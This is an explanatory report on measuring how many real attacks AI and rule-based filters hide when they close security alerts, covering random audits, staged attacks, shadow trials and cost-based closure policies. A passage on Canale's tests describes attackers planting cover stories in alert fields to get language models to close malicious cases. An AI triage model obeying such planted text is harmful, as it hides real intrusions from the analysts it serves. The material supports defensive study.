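A security team can estimate how many attacks it has suppressed by reviewing a random sample of closed alerts, and it can test its filters by staging attacks. If a review of 300 closed alerts finds no attacks, about 100 of every 10,000 closures could still be wrong. Staged attacks cover only techniques that somebody thought to try. Both methods deal directly with suppressed alerts, which most research on explanations does not.

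### Why ordinary figures leave out suppressed attacks

A SOC usually learns whether an alert was real only if somebody investigates it, and Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may get no further review. In the earlier example, the software closed four of the 20 real alerts. The SOC's records could therefore show 16 attacks and no misses, for an apparent recall of 100% when the true figure was 80%.

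Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with the example of bail. A court may want to predict whether defendants will miss their trial or commit another crime if released, but it can observe this only for the defendants it did release. A SOC has one advantage over the court, because a reviewer can still investigate whether a closed alert concerned an attack as long as the logs exist, whereas nobody can find out what a detained defendant would have done.

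Retraining can leave the next model with the same gap. If the SOC labels every closure as harmless, the four hidden attacks become examples of harmless activity, and a new model that closes similar attacks will score as correct. If the SOC leaves closures out of the training data, as Sophos does with AACT, the model avoids those false labels but gets no examples from the alerts it closes. Sophos partly makes up for this by sending analysts a sample of the alerts AACT would have closed, which provides new training labels.

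Statistical correction can't fully replace such reviews. A common method gives extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, but if the software closes every alert of one kind, there are no labelled cases to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels, even when the decision-makers used only recorded information. They propose using experts' consistent decisions to make up for some of the missing labels. In a SOC, this could mean treating a kind of alert as harmless if analysts always close it. That would often be right but would also preserve any mistake that all the analysts make.

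Analysts also use information that nobody records, such as knowing which network services students like. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a case of this kind, in which the available data can only narrow an algorithm's performance to a range. To get a single figure, the researchers assume that every kind of case had some chance of being labelled and that, among cases with the same recorded details, the choice of which to label was unrelated to the outcome. Both assumptions hold by design if the security team chooses closed alerts for review at random.

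### What a clean random audit shows

Suppose a SOC reviews *n* randomly chosen closed alerts and none proves malicious. If *q* is the false omission rate (the share of closed alerts that concern attacks), the chance of such a clean result is:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%. For any higher rate, a sample of this size would contain at least one attack more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which gives a convenient approximation called the rule of three:

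upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and spend 75 minutes on each alert, the average that Prophet's survey respondents gave for a thorough investigation.

| Alerts reviewed, none malicious | Upper bound on false omission rate | Wrong closures possible per 10,000 | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 125 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 375 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 3,750 hours |
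| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 37,500 hours |

A SOC that closes 10,000 alerts a day could therefore review 300 of them, find no real attacks, and still be closing 100 alerts about real attacks every day. The audit can't rule this out, but the bound doesn't mean it is likely.

The weakness is clearest in the example with four attacks among 9,000 closures, where a random sample of 300 would miss all four 87% of the time, even though the system had hidden one attack in five. If the sample contained no attacks, there could still be up to 90 among the closures. Since analysts had found 16 others, the SOC could conclude only that its recall was at least 16 ÷ 106, or about 15%.

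If the sample does contain attacks, the upper bound rises to about 1.6% for one attack in 300 and about 2.1% for two. Each attack is also worth investigating to see whether another alert about the same intrusion stayed open. As with AACT, wrong closures can far outnumber the attacks that escaped notice.

A SOC can spread the work by reviewing ten alerts a day for 30 days, but the result is then an average over the month. If engineers install a new model on day 20, the first 200 reviews apply to the old one.

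### When reviewers miss attacks

The rule of three treats every attack in the sample as an attack that the reviewers find. If they recognise only a share *r* of the attacks, the sample gives a bound on *q* × *r*, and the bound on *q* itself is higher:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *r*)

In Bono's phishing trial, analysts recognised 54% of wrongly cleared attacks when they saw the agent's verdict and reason, and 83% when they worked without AI. If a team reviews 300 closures and finds no errors, the upper bound on its wrong-closure rate is 1.9% at the first recognition rate and 1.2% at the second. Out of 10,000 closures, up to 185 could be wrong in the first case and 120 in the second.

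This favours auditors who don't see the verdict, although they raise more false alarms. In the trial, analysts without AI called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, against 14% for those given verdicts and reasons, and somebody has to look more closely at each of these emails. To reach a bound of 1%, a SOC would need about 360 reviews and 126 closer looks without the verdict, or 560 reviews and 78 closer looks with it. If the phishing figures carry over, hiding the verdict saves work unless a closer look takes more than about four times as long as a first review.

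Hiding the verdict may not be enough if reviewers know the alerts come from the closed pile, because they will expect nearly all of them to be harmless. The SOC can mix the sampled alerts into the ordinary queue and reveal the software's verdict and reasons only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Turcotte and colleagues don't say whether Sophos hides AACT's score on the alerts it samples. If analysts can see the score, a low one could persuade them to agree with a mistaken closure, and the reported error rate of 1.36% would then be too low.

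The value of *r* may also be lower for network alerts than for phishing emails. A SOC can test its own reviewers by adding alerts from known attacks to the audit. If the reviewers recognise 16 out of 20, the estimate of *r* is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. A cautious SOC would use the lower end, which raises a bound of 1% to 1.8%.

### Sampling more where an attack would do more harm

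A purely random sample spends most of its reviews on common, low-risk alerts. A SOC can instead divide its closures into groups and review a larger share of those that involve important systems or suspicious activity. It then has to weight the results by the size of each group:

estimated wrong closures = sum over groups of (closures in the group × share of reviewed alerts that were malicious)

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 closures concern administrator accounts:

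| Group | Closures | Reviewed | Malicious | Estimated wrong closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts | 500 | 100 | 4 | 20 |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 20 wrong closures, a false omission rate of 0.2%. Without weights, four attacks in 300 reviews would suggest a rate of 1.3%, or 133 wrong closures. The extra reviews of administrator accounts were still worthwhile because, if the true rate is 0.2%, a purely random sample of 300 would contain no attacks 55% of the time.

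The drawback is a weaker result for the other alerts. If reviewers check 200 of them and find no wrong closures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the rate of wrong closures, so that group could still contain about 140.

The weights matter for AACT because Sophos gives each category of alert an equal share of the sample. In the six months of data that Turcotte and colleagues analysed, 2,246 of the 4,002 categories produced 99.8% of the alerts. If the closed alerts have a similar mix, about 44% of the sample comes from categories that produce only 0.2% of the alerts. This is a good way to find problems in rare categories, but an unweighted error rate would describe the average category, not the average alert. The researchers give neither the sample size nor the weights, so an outsider can't calculate how uncertain the 1.36% is.

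Every closed alert also needs some chance of being selected for review. If a SOC reviews only the alerts its triage agent closed with low confidence, it learns nothing about the mistakes the agent made with high confidence.

The same applies to alerts that other filters suppressed. In the Sophos pipeline described earlier, even a perfect audit of the learned model's closures would reveal nothing about the severity filter, which set aside nearly 211 million alerts. If just one in a million of those concerned an attack, the filter would have hidden about 211. To show that the rate was no higher than that, analysts would have to review three million randomly chosen alerts and find no attacks, so random auditing of a filter this size can detect only fairly common errors.

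Some suppressions leave no alert to sample. For a tuning exception, engineers can rerun the detection rule without the exception and review a sample of the resulting alerts. For a risk-scoring system, they can sample users and devices whose scores stayed below the threshold, including some with very low scores.

### Attacks with a known answer

With staged attacks, the SOC doesn't have to find a few real attacks among thousands of harmless alerts. It knows which alerts the attack caused, so it can check whether a filter removed each one. This measures recall directly, at least for the attacks in the test.

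Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, used this approach with data from a working SOC. They had 24.5 million alerts from five weeks at an educational institution, but the SOC knew of no security incidents in that period, so they replayed recorded traffic from ten successful attacks, after changing its addresses to match the institution's network. The replay produced 616 alerts, and the researchers inspected each one to confirm that the attack itself had caused it, rather than the way they had inserted the traffic. They labelled the original alerts harmless, so any alerts caused by an unnoticed intruder would have been mislabelled.

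A small number of attacks can't establish high recall. If a filter lets through at least one alert from each of ten staged attacks, the 95% upper bound on the share of attacks it misses is 26%. The 616 alerts don't make the test much stronger, because a filter that hides one alert from an attack is likely to hide similar ones. With 60 different attacks and no misses, the bound falls to about 5%. These bounds apply to real attacks only if the staged ones resemble them, and a SOC can't choose its staged attacks at random from everything intruders might do.

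The method is especially useful for checking changes to the filters. Teuwen and colleagues studied how tuning affects DeepCase, the alert-grouping system that Sophos compared with AACT. They recreated the SOC's own tuning by removing alerts from noisy rules, and in the most aggressive version they applied exceptions meant for single machines to the whole network. An exception that is sensible for one noisy server could hide an attack on any other machine. A SOC could replay the same attacks before and after each change and list the alerts that disappear.

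The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), also recommends exercises. SOAR platforms automate responses to alerts. Agencies from several countries contributed to the guidance, according to the American cybersecurity agency CISA's *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*. The Australian guidance advises organisations to test well-known attack techniques on a schedule, so that they can track improvement, and to balance these with one-off tests of new techniques. Suggested tests include scanning from inside the network, stealing passwords from a computer's memory and contacting an attacker's server. The tests should confirm that systems produce the necessary logs, that the SIEM receives them, and that it raises alerts when it should and not otherwise.

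An exercise can overstate how well a SOC detects attacks if the SOC records only whether it noticed the attack. Analysts might catch the last step of an intrusion after software has closed nine earlier alerts, and a quieter intruder might not take that last step.

The attacks also need to be new to the people who tune the filters, since Canale's system did far worse on attack types written after its tuning. A SOC can keep some attack types secret from its engineers and use them only for testing. Once the engineers have seen the results and fixed the rules, those attacks no longer show how the system handles unfamiliar ones. Even a secret test covers only techniques the testers know.

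### Running a filter without letting it act

Before a SOC lets a new filter close alerts, it can run the filter in the background and record what it would have closed, while analysts handle every alert as usual. If the filter would have closed 5,000 alerts in a month and analysts escalated three of them, the SOC can examine those three before it lets the filter close anything. Analysts shouldn't see the filter's proposed verdicts, because automation bias could lead them to agree with it.

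This test covers only alerts that existing filters let through. It also treats the analysts' decisions as correct, so a real attack that both an analyst and the filter dismiss counts as a success.

Real attacks may also be too rare for a short trial to show how many the filter would miss. If analysts confirm 20 attacks during the month and the filter would have kept all of them, it could still miss up to about 14% of similar attacks. A longer trial helps, but the alerts, the attackers and the filter may change in the meantime. A SOC can add staged attacks during the trial to get more evidence.

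### Working back from a known attack

A SOC may first learn of an intrusion from a customer's complaint or from an alert that analysts did see. Once it confirms the intrusion, it can search for earlier alerts about the same users, devices and addresses, and find out why nobody acted on them. Sophos learned only afterwards of the two intrusions that AACT had missed entirely.

Intrusions discovered after their alerts were suppressed involve real attackers and can show exactly which part of the system failed. Engineers can then search for other alerts that the same exception or model error suppressed. But this method depends on attacks that eventually came to light, so the number of known misses is only a minimum. That number could even fall because a SOC got worse at discovering intrusions.

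### What records an audit needs

To draw a random sample, a SOC needs a complete list of its suppressed alerts, with the time and the component responsible for each. It can't trace an error to its cause unless it also knows which versions of the model, prompt, threshold and exceptions were in force. For each alert it audits, it should record the chance of selection, the reviewer's judgement before seeing the machine's verdict, and the final decision. The chance of selection is needed to weight the results correctly.

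Reviewers also need the original logs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends sending logs to a separate store before the SIEM processes them, because processing can damage them and the source systems may not keep them for long. For organisations new to detection, it suggests keeping administrative and security logs for at least a year, and logs that only provide context for 90 days. Under that policy, a SOC that discovered an intrusion after 120 days might still have the alert it closed but not the logs of surrounding activity that would show whether closing it was reasonable at the time.

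The same guidance advises organisations to make sure they notice when a system stops producing logs. It also warns that a failed query often returns no report, which people can mistake for a sign that nothing happened. It presents this as general advice that each organisation should adapt. It does not advise reviewing a sample of closed alerts, although a SOC that followed its advice on logs would have much of what it needs to do so.

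The American standards agency NIST has drafted advice that deals with AI more directly. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, suggest that organisations using AI for defence should:

- preserve the AI system's logs, inputs, outputs and chains of decisions
- track versions of its configuration, prompts, thresholds and safety rules
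- consider protecting its logs from tampering
- review how it classifies incidents, and pass errors to human analysts early

The document is a preliminary draft of voluntary guidance. Its advice to review classifications would cover wrong benign verdicts, but it doesn't specify how many classifications to review or what error rate to accept. A SOC could follow the advice by checking only the incidents the AI escalated, which would leave out every suppressed alert.

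NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a workshop held that May with more than 400 participants ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI). The agency plans to update its main guide to incident response and to work on monitoring and evidence collection. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the updated guide may include a section on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions by AI systems, which might apply to a triage agent that closes alerts about real attacks. NIST may also extend its log management guide to cover changes to models over their lifetime, the origin of data and the evidence investigators need after an incident.

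## Who or what should be allowed to close an alert?

The evidence best supports letting software close low-risk alerts within limits that people set in advance. Analysts would handle the alerts where a missed attack would do the most harm, and check a random sample of the alerts that the software closed. But most of this evidence comes from one simulation, and there are serious arguments for giving software more authority and for giving it none. The choice depends on how the time it takes to read an alert compares with the harm a missed attack would do.

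### When is an alert not worth reading?

Let *p* be the probability that an alert concerns an attack, *L* the loss if nobody acts on it, and *c* the cost of a review. Closing the alert unread costs *p* × *L* on average. Reviewing it costs *c*, if the reviewer always recognises an attack in time. Closing it unread is therefore cheaper only if:

*p* × *L* < *c*, or *p* < *c* ÷ *L*

This is a case of a general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) that the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if it treats the less likely possibility as true. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

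Suppose a review costs $20 and a missed attack costs $500,000. An alert is then worth reviewing if its chance of being real is above 20 ÷ 500,000, which is 0.004%, or one in 25,000. The $20 pays for half an hour of work at $40 an hour. This is in line with *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026), which assumes 10, 30 or 60 minutes per alert, depending on severity. Chowdhury and Tanvir used a much higher cut-off, 9.1%, because they assumed that a missed attack costs only ten times as much as a review. They also tried ratios from five to 20, but the ratio here is 25,000.

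Two corrections raise the cut-off. The first accounts for attacks that reviewers miss. If they recognise only a share *r* of attacks, the cut-off becomes *c* ÷ (*r* × *L*), which is 0.0074% at the 54% recognition rate from the phishing trial. The second accounts for other alerts. If nine in ten such attacks raise another alert that analysts act on in time, the expected loss from closing this alert falls to $50,000, and the cut-off rises to 0.04%.

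### Why stated confidence is too coarse

Under the original rule, a model could close an alert only if it calculated at least a 99.996% probability that the alert was harmless, and that probability was accurate. Some products and experiments accept a confidence of 90%. If that were the true probability that an alert was harmless, one closure in ten would hide an attack, and the SOC would risk an average of $50,000 per closure to save $20.

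Stated probabilities are rarely accurate enough to decide whether to close an alert. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for the probability that the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 200 cases. On average, their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Legal cases differ from alerts, but even the smaller gap is about 4,000 times the 0.004% cut-off.

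A SOC can instead set the threshold from past results. Elkan recommends this for classifiers that rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) used labelled examples to decide when a language model could name an attack technique on its own. The rate of wrong automatic answers stayed within the chosen limit in 90.3% of set-ups. Li notes that a system can meet such a limit by never automating anything, so a SOC needs to know both how many alerts the system handled and how often it was wrong. The test covered only alerts already known to be attacks, so it doesn't show that the method can safely close harmless ones.

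Even with past results, proving that a group of alerts falls below the cut-off is expensive. By the rule of three, it takes about 3*L* ÷ *c* reviews without finding an attack. At *c* dollars each, those reviews cost about 3*L* in total, whatever the price of a review. In the example, that is 75,000 reviews and $1.5 million, as much as three missed attacks would cost. The expense could be worthwhile only for very common kinds of alert.

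### What changes when analysts run out of time

The simple rule assumes that a SOC can always buy another review for $20. If a team can review only 400 of its 10,000 daily alerts, it should choose the 400 with the highest *p* × *L*. Suppose the lowest-ranked of these has a 0.1% chance of being a $500,000 attack, so that reviewing it prevents an average loss of $500. An alert with a 0.01% chance of being an equally costly attack has an expected loss of $50, which would justify a $20 review by itself, but reviewing it would displace a review worth ten times as much.

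Limited time can therefore justify leaving an alert unread, but the SOC shouldn't record an unread alert as harmless. The same calculation supports hiring more analysts, since each extra $20 review would prevent about $500 of expected loss.

Researchers have studied how to choose alerts for review since at least 2019, when a simulation listed in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* selected alerts under a limit on analysts' capacity. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) compared three methods on 74,909 alerts that analysts had labelled. They required that no more than 10% of the selected alerts be harmless. One method could select almost 300 groups of similar alerts without including a harmless one. Those groups held about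 11,000 alerts, but the test contained 37,205 real threats, so the selection met the 10% limit while leaving out at least 70% of the threats.

Average workload can also be misleading. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), a policy tested on one set of fraud data sent 46% of cases to reviewers on average, below the limit of 50%, but exceeded that limit in 40.8% of the periods tested. A SOC that staffs for the average would have to close or ignore alerts on its busiest days, some of which might be busy because of an attack.

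### Closing benign verdicts unread

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* makes the clearest case for letting software close every alert it judges benign, which Bono calls the "resolve-benign" protocol. Analysts who saw the agent's benign verdicts agreed with most of them, including 46% of the wrong ones. Bono therefore argues that having analysts review these emails adds little protection and takes time away from likely attacks. The protocol helps most when the agent catches most attacks and malicious emails are rare.

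The cost rule gives a different answer for the conditions in the trial. Analysts with the agent's help spent about 1.8 minutes on a harmless email, or $1.20 at $40 an hour. One benign verdict in 20 was wrong, and analysts caught 54% of the wrong ones, so each review prevented an average of 0.027 missed attacks. Reviewing was therefore worthwhile if a missed phishing email costs more than about $44, not counting time spent on false alarms. If only one verdict in 1,000 were wrong, that threshold would be about $2,200.

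The right policy therefore depends on the agent's error rate, which a SOC can't measure if nobody reads the closed emails. Analysts also did much better without seeing the agent's verdict, so a SOC could hide it from them instead of ending review.

Better models strengthen the case for delegation. In the two sets of alerts that Jajodia and colleagues used, GPT-5 recognised 52 of 55 real attacks. If it missed the same share of attacks in a SOC where 0.2% of alerts are real, about 0.011% of its closures would be wrong. If each missed attack cost $500,000, the expected loss per closure would be about $55, still more than the $20 cost of a review. At $100,000 per attack, it would be about $11, and closing the alert unread would be cheaper. Fifty-five attacks are too few to establish whether a particular SOC would save money by closing alerts unread.

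Another argument for autonomy is financial. Casoria and colleagues found that most uses of language models in SOCs would lose money under their assumptions. With the most accurate models, a SOC could recover an investment of about 10% of its operating costs. Full autonomy raised that to between 80% and 90%, while removing the cost of redoing the model's mistakes raised it only to 20%. But their analysis treats an error as extra work for analysts and assumes that the final quality matches human work. It therefore appears to leave out the loss from an attack that nobody notices, which is the main objection to closing alerts unread.

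### Keeping every closure with a person

Some vendors, including Expel, let the agent investigate alerts but leave closing them to an analyst. The best-documented example of this arrangement is the AI companion that Banstola and colleagues built inside a university SOC. Two doctoral students worked regular shifts there as tier 1 analysts for about 14 months and took notes on how the team handled tickets. They noticed that the team spent most of its time copying details between systems and relatively little on judgement.

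The Companion automated the copying. For a suspicious outside address, it checked the reputation, found the internal computer that had contacted the address, and looked up that computer's owner. It then drafted a report with screenshots. All its tools were read-only, so it could not close a ticket or disable an account. It used models hosted inside the organisation, and analysts could write their own instructions for it.

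For the last four months, the researchers invited experienced analysts to use it if they wished. The analysts made the final decision on each of the 108 tickets in the study:

| Part of the Companion's draft | Tickets where analysts kept it |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 (91%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |
| Recommended action | 74 (69%) |

Analysts evidently treated the evidence and the judgement separately. Of the 36 verdicts they changed, 34 became less serious and two more serious. They therefore used their control mainly to close tickets that the Companion had left open. The study can't show whether analysts would have caught a wrong closure, because they kept every benign verdict and nobody checked those verdicts independently.

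They did catch other errors. The Companion once named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. In another case, the Companion treated malware mentioned in an alert's background notes as if it were on the user's computer. Both mistakes made activity look more dangerous than the evidence justified.

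The two fastest frequent users took a median of 7.6 and 9.9 minutes per ticket, and estimated that a ticket took them about 15 and 10 to 20 minutes by hand. Banstola and colleagues put the saving for the three most frequent users at 30% to 50%, based partly on such estimates. Use grew quickly, and analysts ran 47.9% of the SOC's tickets through the Companion in the last four weeks. One said they no longer worked without it. Nobody sent it a message after the opening request on 91 of the 108 tickets. That may mean the drafts were good, but it also shows how an approval step can become routine.

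Whether people can close every alert depends on volume. At 7.6 minutes per alert, two people could handle about 100 alerts a day, the median in the Prophet survey. The average in the Crogl survey, 4,330 a day, would take 69 people working eight hours without a break. At that volume, the SOC has to leave alerts unread or let analysts approve closures in seconds, which is too little time to review them.

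### Setting limits before the model decides

Under the third arrangement, fixed rules reserve some alerts for people and let software close the rest. The cost rule supports this because a SOC often knows more about *L* than about *p*. Software can look up whether an account has administrator rights, but it can only estimate the probability that an intruder controls the account. The cut-off is 0.4% for a loss of $5,000 and 0.004% for a loss of $500,000. A rule can therefore send every administrator alert to an analyst, however low the model's estimate of *p*. The loss from a wrongly closed laptop alert has to include whatever the intruder could reach from the laptop.

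Canale provides the main evidence. With such limits, Gemini 4 missed none of the simulated attacks in three runs and four in the next three. Canale also tested an attacker who wrote cover stories into fields they controlled, such as a note that a debugging program was approved for an urgent repair. The attacker saw only the verdict and tried again after each failure. Within eight attempts, flash-lite closed 56% of the cases it had not closed without a cover story, or 30% when its authority was limited. Gemini 4, which the attacker could try four times, closed 17% without limits and 8% with them.

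The limits helped because some of them don't depend on the model's assessment. But a fixed rule protects only the alerts it covers, so an attack with a low risk score may still be among those the machine is allowed to close. Random audits can show how often that happens. Together, the limits and audits address the main weakness of closing alerts unread, without requiring a person to approve thousands of alerts a day. They haven't been tested in a comparable way in a working SOC.

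### Keeping the criteria current

Rules for closing alerts go out of date. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese technology company Baidu that rewrites them based on analysts' recent decisions. Each set of rules is a document of at most a few thousand words that tells a language model how to investigate and judge one kind of alert.

REFINE drafts the document from 100 past alerts. It then tests the draft on small batches, gives the mistakes to a language model and asks for a revision, for up to three rounds per batch. Of the 100 alerts, the final document must escalate every one that analysts had escalated. REFINE chooses the most accurate version that meets this requirement. If no version does, all alerts of that kind go to people.

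Chen and colleagues tested the documents on 150 later alerts of each kind. These figures are averages over three runs, with the counts worked out from the published rates:

| Kind of alert | Real threats missed | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0 of 66 | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | about 12 of 60 | 76% |
| Password theft | 0 of 19 | 47% |
| Contact with attackers' servers | 0 of 5 | 98% |

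These results are directly relevant to suppression because they include the alerts REFINE would have closed. For suspicious programs, about 15% of those alerts were real threats, even though REFINE had missed no threats in the earlier alerts. Its recall of 80.7% was well above the 49% and 58% of two other methods for rewriting instructions, but only slightly above the 77.3% of the same model with no special instructions. The result for attackers' servers is based on only five threats. The labels came from analysts' ordinary decisions, so an attack that analysts had dismissed would count as harmless.

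REFINE failed more safely on the password-theft alerts. Nearly 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared in the earlier period, and REFINE escalated many of them. This gave analysts more work, but REFINE did not hide any known attack.

After deployment, people check a sample of the closed alerts. One missed threat triggers an immediate rewrite of the document, and a significant fall in accuracy brings the next one forward. Each rewrite starts from the latest alerts and discards the old examples. Chen and colleagues argue that old examples can preserve outdated judgements, such as treating an address as urgent after the firewall has begun to block it. But without the old examples, the new document may miss a rare attack that did not occur in the latest period. A SOC could reduce that risk by keeping a separate set of staged attacks that every new version must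 escalate. The published experiments test only one round of rewriting.

### Making a wrong closure easier to undo

A SOC can also reduce *L* by making closures reversible. The alert must stay searchable, with its original logs, and the closing software should not delete evidence or create a lasting exception. If reopening catches half of the wrongly closed attacks before they cause damage, the expected loss halves and the cut-off doubles, from 0.004% to 0.008%.

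A closed alert should reopen automatically when new evidence appears. Suppose software closes the Singapore login alert at 9:45, and at 14:00 the account begins forwarding mail to an outside address. The SIEM can search for closed alerts about the same account, device or network address, reopen the login alert and send it to an analyst with the mail-forwarding alert. Otherwise the analyst might see only the mail-forwarding alert, which could look harmless by itself.

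An alert under review should come with a record of its earlier investigation. In AIDA, each new round of searching continues from a ledger of earlier rounds. Tsegai and colleagues used this ledger within a single investigation, but a similar record would let a reviewer see which searches had already run and which now need repeating.

Reopening a closed alert doesn't help if the attack raises no further alert, or if the intruder has already copied the data. Some closures therefore also need a scheduled second check, as the 3CX malware's seven-day wait showed.

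Tuning exceptions need an expiry date because they can hide future alerts as well as the one that prompted them. The team should record who added each exception, why, and when it ends. Before renewing one, an engineer can review a sample of the alerts it hid. If many exceptions expire on the same day, the returning alerts could swamp the team, so the dates should be spread out. An exception should also end early if the reason for it no longer applies, such as when the company retires the authorised scanner it covers.

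A model's permission to close alerts can expire in the same way, when its audit results become too old, but the expiry needs testing too. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* describes a safeguard meant to return every case to human review once conditions had changed by a set amount. In one stress test, the system was still automating 99.2% of cases at that point because the safeguard's setting did not suit the data.
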